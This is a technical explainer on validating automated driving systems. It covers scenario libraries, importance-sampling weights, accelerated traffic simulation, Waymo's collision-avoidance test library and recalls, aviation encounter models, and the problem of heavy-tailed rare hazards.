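The method is sound if the counts come from real driving. With counts in the assumed real proportions, the result would have been 0.106, which would have revealed the skew. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration. They list as future work the problem that suites and reference data "often stem from the same limited real-world dataset", which can hide shared biases.

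Circular references can be hard to spot. A developer who extracts a library from a fleet's recordings and then checks its proportions against those recordings will find a close match even if the fleet never drives in snow. Splitting the recordings into a training set and a test set does not help, because both halves lack snow. Data from outside the fleet can reveal the gap. Hiller and colleagues (2022) compare recorded driving with data from weather services, traffic counters, OpenStreetMap and accident databases. These sources can show that a library has too little rain or too much motorway driving, but weather data, for example, does not include how much room drivers leave when they cut in.

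## Can a library with the wrong proportions still give a sound estimate of risk?

Developers fill their libraries with dangerous scenarios because they expect to find more faults per test that way. Whether they do depends on which scenarios trigger the system's faults.

### When a skewed library finds more faults

Take an ODD with ten classes of scenario and a budget of 1,000 tests. Equal allocation gives each class 100 tests, while random driving gives each class a number in proportion to its exposure. The table shows how likely each approach is to miss two invented faults:

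| | Fault in a rare class | Fault in a common class |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the class | 0.1% | 90% |
| Share of the class in which the ADS fails | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that equal allocation misses the fault | 0.003% | 90% |
| Chance that random driving misses the fault | 90% | 41% |

If a fault lies in the rare class and one test in ten there triggers it, the chance that 100 tests of that class all miss it is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Random driving triggers the same fault once in 10,000 scenarios, so the chance that 1,000 random scenarios all miss it is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. If the fault instead lies in the common class and one test in 1,000 there triggers it, the chance that 100 tests of that class all miss it is $0.999^{100}$, also about 90%. About 900 of the 1,000 random scenarios fall in the common class, so random driving has only a 41% chance of missing that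 fault.

Both results fit the rule Zhao and colleagues prove, which puts the turning point at an exposure of 1/n, here 10%. They adapted their model from *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998). Frankl and colleagues judged a testing method by how rarely the software fails in use after developers have repaired whatever the tests found. Earlier studies had mostly used the chance of detecting at least one failure.

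These measures can rank equal allocation and random driving differently. Suppose one ADS has both faults and so fails in 10 of every 10,000 scenarios, and every repair works perfectly. Equal allocation is almost certain to find at least one fault, whereas random driving misses both 37% of the time. But random driving gives a lower expected failure rate after repairs, 4.6 per 10,000 compared with 8.1 for equal allocation, because the fault that equal allocation nearly always finds causes only a tenth of the failures.

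That comparison treats all failures as equally harmful, as Frankl and colleagues do. If a failure in the rare class did more than about five times as much harm as one in the common class, equal allocation would leave less expected harm. Frankl and colleagues also note that a tester may sometimes prefer a modest, nearly certain gain to a larger, uncertain one.

Some faults can appear in several classes of scenario. An ADS that misjudges the distance of dark-coloured cars might fail in cut-ins, at junctions and in car parks. Zhao and colleagues show that if such a fault is equally easy to find in every class, it makes no difference how the tester divides the budget between classes. Scenario testing is then better than random driving only if its cases within each class trigger the fault more often.

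The argument that fixing "5,000-year bugs" does little for safety also depends on fleet size. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, accumulates 5,000 years of operation every year. Each such bug would therefore cause about one failure a year across the fleet, and would be worth fixing if that failure were a fatal crash.

Long before self-driving cars, software engineers disagreed about whether tests should match expected use. The Cleanroom development method generally skipped debug testing and relied on random tests drawn from expected use. Beizer, who wrote about software testing, argued that this led to "false confidence". Frankl and colleagues found the empirical studies on both sides inconclusive. For driving, Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and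 argue that testers should not concentrate on rare cases alone. Because most driving is also ordinary, each unusual encounter could still be much riskier than an ordinary one. But the finding suggests that a library with hardly any ordinary driving would miss faults that matter.

### Correcting the proportions with weights

To estimate risk, the tester has to undo the skew. The risk formula does this class by class, and importance sampling does it test by test. Let p(x) be the real probability of scenario x, q(x) the probability that the tester selects it, and f(x) equal 1 if the ADS crashes in it and 0 if not. The true crash probability is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all scenarios. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

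$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

The middle expression is an average over scenarios selected with probability q, so the tester can estimate it by running n tests drawn from the skewed library and counting each crash as p/q of a crash. The ratio p/q is called the importance weight.

The equal-thirds library from the three-class example shows the correction at work. With 3,000 tests, the expected results are:

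| Class | Real share | Weight | Expected crashes | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 98.9% | 2.967 | 0.001 | 0.99 per million |
| Cut-ins | 1% | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 per million |
| Pedestrian from behind a van | 0.1% | 0.003 | 10 | 10 per million |

The contributions add up to the true risk of 12 per million, whereas the raw crash rate was about 1 in 300. But the estimate matches the true risk only when averaged over many runs. A typical run has about ten crashes, all with pedestrians, and gives an estimate of about 10 per million. About one run in 1,000 also includes a crash in ordinary driving, whose large weight raises the estimate to roughly 1,000 per million.

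The equal-thirds library reduces the number of tests needed only about fourfold because of those rare, heavily weighted crashes. For a standard error of 10%, a tester needs about 8.3 million tests in natural proportions and 2.1 million in equal thirds. Myers and Saigol accept a similar limit in their scheme, which leaves a proportionately large error margin where severe outcomes are rare, such as driving on an empty road.

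To reduce the number of tests further, the tester has to find the dangerous moments within ordinary driving. Suppose every crash in ordinary driving happens in the one scenario in 10,000 where a neighbouring driver drifts out of lane. If the tester runs only those scenarios in place of the ordinary third, the same precision takes about 42,000 tests, a two-hundredth of the original number. This reduction depends on the other 9,999 in every 10,000 ordinary scenarios being free of crashes.

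### Wrong weights and missing scenarios

Suppose pedestrians actually step out from behind vans in 0.3% of scenarios, not the assumed 0.1%. The true risk is then about 32 per million, but the weighted estimate is still 12. Running more tests narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure, and the tester can't detect the mistake from the results. When a scenario is a chain of events, the errors in their probabilities multiply. A tester who overestimates the probability of each of ten successive manoeuvres by 10% overestimates the probability of the whole chain by a factor of 2.6.

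A scenario that the tester never selects contributes nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs on the road. The method therefore requires q(x) to be above zero wherever the ADS might crash. In the 42,000-test design, q is zero for almost all ordinary driving. If the ADS sometimes brakes for a shadow in those untested scenarios and a lorry hits it from behind, adding 5 crashes per million scenarios, the true risk rises from 12 to 17 per million but the estimate stays at 12.

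The average weight can reveal some gaps in the tests. If the tests can reach every scenario, the weights of all the tests, including those without a crash, average 1. In the 42,000-test design they average about 0.011, because the tests represent only 1.1% of driving and the estimate relies on an assumption for the other 98.9%. This check can't reveal a hazard missing from p, such as a mattress falling off a roof rack, because the listed exposures add up to 100% without it.

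A selection probability just above zero usually produces an estimate that is too low but looks stable. If a class makes up one scenario in 1,000 on the road but one in a million in the tests, each crash in it has a weight of 1,000. Most runs contain no such crash, so their estimates leave out the class's risk and don't show the jump that one such crash would cause.

Many curated libraries have no q, because engineers chose the scenarios by hand. Such a library (Waymo's is an example) can expose faults, but without weights it cannot by itself give a crash rate. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to weight a small fixed set when testers can run perhaps five or ten tests. With so few, importance sampling may be far off. The method gives each test a weight equal to the total exposure of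 all the scenarios that are more similar to it than to any other test in the set.

In the earlier cut-in example, gaps average 18 metres with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the set has tests at 3, 13 and 23 metres, and the car crashes only at 3. The 3-metre test represents every gap below 8 metres, so the estimated crash probability is 1 in 44. If the car crashes only below 5 metres, the true probability is about 1 in 215, so the estimate is about five times too high. Li and colleagues reduce such errors by choosing the set that works best across a range of simulated stand-ins for the car. In their cut-in experiment, this method gave smaller errors than conventional ones. Their guarantee holds only if the real car behaves like one of the stand-ins, which a tester cannot know beforehand.

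### Accelerated traffic at the University of Michigan

In real traffic, many drivers make choices from moment to moment. Researchers at the University of Michigan apply importance sampling to those choices. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that inserting a few adversarial manoeuvres into otherwise natural simulated traffic greatly reduces the miles a test requires.

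At each step of the simulation, a model of human driving gives every surrounding vehicle a probability for each possible manoeuvre. Most vehicles simply follow the model. When one of them could endanger the car under test, the software makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely and records the change. Suppose the driver alongside would cut in at this moment with probability one in a million, and the software raises this to one in a hundred. If the vehicle cuts in, the software divides the weight of the whole drive by 10,000. If it stays in lane, the weight rises by about 1%. The final weight is the product over all steps:

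$$W(x) = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step k, $u_k$ is what the other vehicles do next, P is the probability that they do this in natural traffic, and q is the probability that they do it in the test. At steps where the software changes nothing, the ratio is 1.

The hard part is deciding which manoeuvres to make more likely, and by how much. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Very few moments of driving affect whether a crash happens, so an ordinary learning algorithm receives almost no useful signal. They therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data. In a trial where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned a task on which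 the standard algorithm had made no progress.

For the crash-rate task, they based the reward on the variance of the estimate:

$$r(x) = -\,I(x)\,W_q(x)\,W_b(x)$$

I(x) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. $W_q$ is the drive's weight under the sampling rule that the network is learning, and $W_b$ is its weight under the rule that generated the training drives. The reward is therefore lowest for crashes with large weights, which make an estimate change sharply. Maximising the average reward minimises the variance.

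### How Feng and colleagues checked the speed-up

To check the method, Feng and colleagues ran the same simulated traffic without acceleration. Each drive covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway:

| | Natural simulated traffic | Accelerated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Drives simulated | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per drive before weighting | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 312 |
| Drives required for a 30% margin of error | 190 million | 91,000 |

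After weighting, the crash rates, crash types, severities and near misses agreed within the precision of the experiment. The last row gives a speed-up of about 2,100. This is smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency in the accelerated traffic because those crashes had unequal weights, so each one provided less information than a crash in natural traffic would.

The comparison is a good one because the brute-force estimate does not depend on the weights. But at those rates, the 234 million natural drives contained only about 37 crashes, too few to detect an error of 10% or 20% in the overall rate. The estimates for individual crash types are based on even fewer.

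Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They tested a second driving model in the same traffic without retraining the network and still needed only about a thousandth of the drives. On a simulated copy of a busy German roundabout, they needed 3,760 tests instead of 8.91 million. These figures are based on the number of tests and exclude the computing used to train the network.

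One badly trained sampler underestimated the crash rate. Its network was trained only on drives generated by its own current sampling rule. Crashes became more common during training, which looked like progress, and a tester without a brute-force answer for comparison might not have noticed the error. Feng and colleagues prove that the best training data come mostly from drives that the sampling rule seldom produces. A network trained only on its own drives rarely receives examples of the crashes it undersamples, so further training does little to correct the error. They solved the problem by generating the training drives with a separate, fixed rule.

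### Testing a complete driving system

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in accelerated traffic of this kind. The software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, including its junctions and roundabouts. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles.

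The same laps also revealed faults. At a small roundabout, when another vehicle edged in from one position, the software replanned its path and got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. At a junction, the car stopped in the middle of a left turn because its software predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive through. A tester who keeps track of the weights can therefore use one set of runs both to find faults and to estimate risk.

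Autoware.Universe also took the separate Behavioral Competency Test and passed 6 of its 14 parts. In the part where a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79% of cases. That figure can't be used to estimate how often the car would hit pedestrians in traffic, because the cases in this test are not weighted.

A car that crashes every 330 miles hardly needs accelerated testing, since ordinary simulation would soon produce plenty of crashes. A car about as safe as a human driver is harder to test because it would cover more than 300,000 miles between crashes. The Autoware result shows that the procedure works on a complete driving system, but Feng and colleagues' brute-force comparison is better evidence that it works for rare crashes.

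### The traffic model behind the estimate

Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased because its estimates agree, on average, with those from natural simulated traffic. The weights cannot correct a difference between simulated and real traffic, because they take p from the simulation. If simulated drivers run red lights half as often as real ones, both sets of estimates will still agree on average, but they will be wrong by the same amount.

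The traffic model therefore needs its own evidence. Data for the Mcity simulations come from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a page from CCAT, a transport research centre that helped fund the work. Such recordings show how people normally drive but contain very few crashes.

Liu and colleagues fill this gap by adding human error to the model. At every step, each simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The software repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crash types resembles the real one. After this adjustment, the simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data.

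That is close, but the researchers tuned the model to crash statistics, so the agreement is weak evidence that it gets the causes right. Many combinations of errors would give the same human crash rate and very different results for an ADS. Here are two invented traffic models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous lapses by other drivers, per million miles | 100 | 10 |
| Share that a human driver fails to avoid | 3% | 30% |
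| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 |
| Share that the ADS fails to avoid | 10% | 10% |
| ADS crashes per million miles | 10 | 1 |

Both models reproduce the human crash rate exactly, but the ADS is more than three times as dangerous as a human driver in model A and a third as dangerous in model B. To tell which model is more accurate, researchers would need to count lapses that ended harmlessly, which crash statistics omit.

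Liu and colleagues also gave the ADS, Autoware, the true position of every object, so their tests could not produce a crash caused by the software failing to detect a pedestrian. In importance sampling terms, such crashes had a selection probability of zero. They acknowledge this gap and suggest adding simulated sensor data. The tests also assumed daylight, sunny or cloudy weather and a speed limit of 30 mph.

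The software judges how dangerous a manoeuvre is by estimating whether a human driver would crash in the ADS's place, so it makes situations that are hard for people more common. A fault that appears where people have no difficulty, such as braking for a shadow, still occurs in the simulation, but only at about its natural rate. The risk estimate remains unbiased in theory, but the tester gets little or no speed-up for that kind of crash.

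Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by comparing failure rates. The tester runs similar scenarios on the road and in simulation, then calculates the probability that the two rates differ by no more than a set tolerance. In their example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the probability of agreement is 83%, short of the 95% required. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the probability only to 91%. The simulator passes once an improvement brings its near-miss rate up to 2.9%.

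A tolerance of two percentage points is generous when the rate is only 3.4%. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method works poorly for rare failures. If a crash has a probability of one in a million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, so a simulator that never produces a crash would pass. They conclude that trusting a simulator also requires evidence about its physics and how well its developers built it.

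### Aviation: scenarios with frequencies attached

Aviation engineers have worked with scenario frequencies for decades. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews how engineers test both. Since the 1980s, they have mainly used encounter models, which give the probabilities of different ways two aircraft might fly near each other.

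For the models that preceded ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and elsewhere used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They searched the tracks for encounters, extracted variables such as altitude and speed, and fitted a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. The probability of a complete situation is the product of one term per variable:

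$$P(x_1, \dots, x_m) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P\bigl(x_j \mid \text{the variables with arrows into } x_j\bigr)$$

The arrows preserve the links between variables, as a joint distribution does for cut-ins. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so fast aircraft are rarer at low altitude in the model.

One network generates the starting situation. A second, called a dynamic Bayesian network, generates the flight paths by using the values at each moment to produce those at the next. If the aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, the model generates both paths together, because a controller's instructions link them. If the pilots rely on their own eyes, it generates each path independently.

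Engineers then run the encounters with and without the avoidance system and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The risk ratio compares the results:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\theta_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_i p_i\,\theta_i^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of encounters of type i, and $\theta_i$ is the probability that such an encounter ends in a near mid-air collision. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it and 62-fold if both have it and the pilots respond, which are ratios of about 0.125 and 0.016. Many of the simulated encounters would have ended safely without the system, so the ratio also includes any collisions that the system causes. Wu's method for cars cannot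 count those collisions.

The ratio of risk with the system to risk without it is easier to calculate than a crash rate because the number of encounters per flight hour cancels out, but it still depends on the mix of encounters. If a system leaves 10% of the risk in one type of encounter and 50% in another, and both types are equally dangerous without it, the ratio is 0.3 when the types are equally common and 0.14 when the first makes up 90% of encounters.

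Near mid-air collisions can be so rare that plain simulation would take billions of runs, so engineers use importance sampling here too. One technique, the cross-entropy method, adjusts the selection probabilities over several rounds. Assumptions about people matter as much as they do on the road. The 62-fold figure assumes that both crews follow TCAS advice, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed conflicting instructions from air traffic control instead.

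Flight tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on the encounter model. During the development of the airliner version of ACAS X, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to validate the simulations. A later nine-month trial in normal operations led to changes in the alerting and tracking software. In service, TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast a report each time they tell a pilot to manoeuvre, so analysts can keep comparing real encounters with the model's assumptions.

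### Drones and other new airspace users

The original encounter models stop at 500 feet above the ground because radar positions were too uncertain below that, but small drones fly lower. Since 2018, researchers have built models that reach down to 50 feet, using position reports that aircraft broadcast and a volunteer network collects. In *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, Underhill and Weinert (2021) generated a million flight paths from each of several models to test whether one type of aircraft can stand in for another.

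Two models overlap to the extent that their flight paths fall into the same bins, such as the same altitude layer and class of airspace. The old radar model and the new helicopter model overlapped by only 50% on starting altitude and airspace class. More than half of the helicopters were between 500 and 1,200 feet, compared with less than a quarter of the aircraft in any other model. Over complete flights, the two models overlapped by 88% on acceleration, 93% on rate of climb or descent and 95% on turn rate. A tester could therefore use the old model for much of how helicopters manoeuvre, but not for where they fly, which strongly affects a drone's risk of meeting one.

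Underhill and Weinert caution that low-altitude coverage varies widely by place and time. Aircraft without transponders do not appear in the data, so the researchers assume that they fly like similar aircraft that have them. This assumption has some support for single-engine aeroplanes, because the newer model agrees closely with the radar model, which earlier work had compared with aircraft that carried no transponder. The researchers are less confident about multi-engine aircraft. The models also do not include traffic density, so a drone operator who wants a collision rate per hour needs another source for it.

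Some new types of aircraft have too little traffic to record. Katz and colleagues say modellers must then rely on expert knowledge, as they have for air taxis. Even good data can go out of date. TCAS's designers built it around 1990s traffic, and it began to give pilots too many unnecessary alerts as the skies became busier. Air taxis and delivery drones may change the traffic again, including how existing aircraft encounter one another.

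## How often does the road produce conflicts that a library lacks?

A developer can look for gaps in a library by checking whether it contains the conflicts that the developer's cars meet on the road. Waymo did this before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the library and the result. The paper dates from December 2022, when those services used only roads with speed limits up to 30 mph. Waymo has since taken its cars onto freeways.

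The library covers conflicts in which the ADS is in the responder role, meaning that another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light in front of the car, and the ADS has to react. It excludes sensor failures and other faults in the car itself, which Waymo tests for in other ways.

### How Waymo filled the library

Engineers began with a formal vocabulary that describes who is involved in an encounter, where each party starts and ends, which manoeuvres they make, and what signs or signals are present. They combined these terms into a long list of possible encounters, then removed those that the ODD excludes and those that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two cars from opposite directions both turning right. They also considered conditions that might make an encounter harder, such as a blocked view, a steep hill or low sun.

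The engineers then compared the list with American crash databases, including FARS, CRSS and CISS, to confirm that it covered every known type of crash. Because those databases contain little about the seconds before impact, they also used SHRP2, dashcam footage and recordings from Waymo's own cars. These sources also supplied realistic speeds and accelerations.

Kusano and colleagues chose a limited number of cases for each situation. They estimate that testing every possible appearance of every object could multiply the number of scenarios by hundreds or thousands. They also avoided filling the library with very easy or impossible cases, because the test compares the ADS with a model of a human driver and cannot show a difference if both always avoid the collision or both always crash.

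The library's mix of scenarios therefore differs from the road's by design. Kusano and colleagues write that scenarios in the Collision Avoidance Testing (CAT) library "do not have an associated weighting function", so nothing links a scenario to its probability of occurring. They do not try to estimate a crash rate. They call the library "representative" in the sense that it covers the kinds of conflict a car might reasonably encounter.

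### An attentive driver as the pass mark

The model driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is sober and always watching the developing danger. Real drivers sometimes look away, so no human population drives this well. The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear:

$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b\,t_{\text{ramp}}$$

Here $t_{\text{ramp}}$ is the time from the start of the surprising event until it is fully evident, and researchers fitted a and b to recordings of people who had their eyes on the road. Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering a, and it uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. At 30 mph, lowering a by 0.2 seconds gives the model an extra 2.7 metres to brake.

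The simulator runs the model three times, once braking, once swerving left and once swerving right, and Waymo counts the best outcome. A human would have to choose immediately and might choose wrongly. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model reduced serious-injury risk by 84% when it took the responder's place.

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 safety groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. In each group, the ADS must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model, so good results in one group cannot offset poor results in another. The ADS must also meet this standard for all vehicle conflicts combined and for all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined.

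Within a group, though, every scenario counts equally. Suppose a group has 90 scenarios in which a car turns left across the ADS's path and 10 in which a car turns right. If the ADS has five fewer collisions than the model in the left turns and five more in the right turns, it passes. But if right turns are the more common conflict on the road, the ADS could still collide more often there than the model would.

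The version for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The ADS met the standard. All the tests ran in simulation, mostly using sensor data recorded on a closed track. To check the simulator, engineers repeated about 70 scenarios on the track with soft mannequins and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests did.

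### From a suburb to a dense city

Many of the scenarios came from Waymo's earlier service around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Engineers analysed recordings made in the new areas, with safety drivers on board, to find out what those areas would add. Conflicts were too rare to count, so they counted circumstances that could lead to conflicts.

A Waymo car was 50 times more likely to encounter over 20 pedestrians within 10 seconds in San Francisco than in Chandler. Across San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, people on scooters and skateboards passed close by at speed 17 times as often. Waymo added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

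Such a shift can greatly affect risk. If crowds accounted for 0.2% of the ADS's risk in Chandler, a 50-fold increase in exposure would raise their share to about 9% in San Francisco, assuming nothing else changed. A library without weights cannot represent this change in exposure, so its engineers can only add scenarios where coverage looks thin.

### One simulated collision in four was missing

During road testing, a safety driver sometimes takes over from the ADS. Engineers then simulate what would have happened without the takeover. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 of these events in which the ADS was in the responder role and the simulation ended in a collision. The library did not cover 106 of them (25%), so Waymo added scenarios for those. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking spot or driveway in an unexpected way.

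If the events are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the missing share is about 21% to 30%. Test cars drive the same streets repeatedly, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The 25% is a share of simulated collisions, and calculating a rate of new conflicts per mile would require the mileage. The figure may also overstate how much the library lacked. The sample includes only events that the ADS was on course to fail, and if engineers had already tuned the software on the library, the remaining failures would tend to involve conflicts outside the library. However, the sample omits any danger that the safety driver did not notice in time to take over.

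The result also depends on what counts as covered, which Waymo's own staff decided. A review with broader categories might have treated every vehicle leaving a parking spot or driveway as one situation that the library already covered. Reclassifying those 46 events would lower the share missing from the library to 60 out of 419, or 14%.

The other 313 collisions, three quarters of the sample, came from situations that the engineers had already included in the library. The ADS would still have crashed, though some of the crashes may have been unavoidable and the software was still in development.

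Kusano and colleagues expect the library to converge on a representative set through repeated additions. A single batch of events cannot confirm this. The best evidence would be a series of new batches in which the share of events missing from the library keeps falling. Measuring that share would be a direct version of the Good-Turing estimate of unseen types.

### When do companies stop adding scenarios?

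Other developers also have to decide when a library is complete enough. For *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine testing practitioners at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. Most worked for large vehicle manufacturers, in jobs ranging from system tester to managing director.

The researchers identified 13 challenges in four areas. The first area was whether the scenarios are adequate. Practitioners worried about incomplete coverage, unrealistic generated scenarios and databases that lack the variety of real traffic. The other areas were how closely simulation matches the deployed car, practical problems such as failures that nobody can reproduce, and how to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Practitioners could expand their libraries, mainly by adding road data and generated scenarios, but none described an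 established method for judging when coverage or realism was good enough.

They combined several kinds of evidence, including requirements set before testing, coverage figures and engineering experience. Two described a saturation rule, under which the system is released once it has driven enough miles and consistently behaves as expected. One of them said it was hard to know how many miles were enough. Others said deadlines and equipment limited how much they could test.

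Nine interviews are too few to describe an industry, and the researchers recruited seven of the interviewees through existing contacts. Still, if three in ten companies had an accepted rule for sufficient coverage, a random sample of nine would include none of them only 4% of the time. This sample was not random and had no American company, so the result only roughly indicates that such rules are uncommon.

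### Was the scenario missing or badly handled?

Problems in service could reveal what a library lacks, but an incident alone does not show whether developers failed to test the situation or tested it and still got it wrong.

The best-known case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. In its recall notice the following month, Cruise blamed software that could make the car pull over after certain collisions when it should have stayed still. The notice does not establish whether Cruise had tested for a person trapped under the car. A library of collision-avoidance scenarios could easily miss this hazard, because such scenarios usually end at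 the impact.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release in August 2025. The ADS had a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do, and afterwards it sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and drove on. The software therefore recognised the situation but handled it badly because of the update. The recall report does not mention whether Waymo's tests included a long wait behind a bus.

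Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. A letter from the Austin school district, in NHTSA's files, lists 19 violations in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix. But *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the total had reached 24 by mid-January, even though Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December.

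One of the January violations had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, the car stopped and prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. A test of the driving software alone could miss this failure because it depended on a person's reply.

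In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of Waymo's software fix, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus violations NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both statements can be true if later changes worked, but citations miss any violation that nobody recorded.

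**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. Again, the driving system recognised the hazard but responded badly, and no public information shows whether Waymo had tested that response. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

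The evidence from closed freeway lanes is more mixed. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones. In May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the ADS either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A failure to recognise a zone could mean that the tests lacked that arrangement of signs and cones, or that they included it and the software still failed on the road. The recall report does not show which explanation is correct.

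Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its November recall covers 4,488 cars. Waymo had no final fix by the end of that month, although its engineers knew about the hazard by then.

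A second Waymo recall in November followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. This situation would count as covered in a library with the scenario "officer directs traffic", but might be missing from one with finer categories such as "officer disappears from view". Waymo completed a software update on 6 November.

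None of Waymo's four problems was a typical responder-role conflict, in which another road user's sudden action forces an emergency manoeuvre. The library that Kusano and colleagues describe could therefore have covered every conflict in its scope and still missed all four. Waymo relies on other methods for such hazards, including hazard analysis and simulations based on recorded drives.

### Are there too many hazards to list?

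Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that rare hazards may be too numerous to fix one at a time. Hazards have a heavy tail when each kind is extremely rare but there are so many kinds that a car keeps encountering new ones.

The table compares two hypothetical worlds in which surprises are equally common at the start. In both, a developer permanently fixes each kind of surprise after it first appears.

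| | 100 kinds, each once per 100,000 miles | 1 million kinds, each once per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises per million miles at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 1 million miles of driving and fixing | 0.05 | 999 |
| After 271 million miles | Almost 0 | 763 |
| After 1 billion miles | Almost 0 | 368 |

In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, a million miles of testing finds nearly all of them. In the world with far more kinds, the same testing finds about 1,000 and hardly reduces the rate of surprises. Three quarters of the surprises in that world would remain after 271 million miles, roughly what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A developer can tell which world it is in from the share of new surprises that match earlier ones, but not from the initial rate of surprises.

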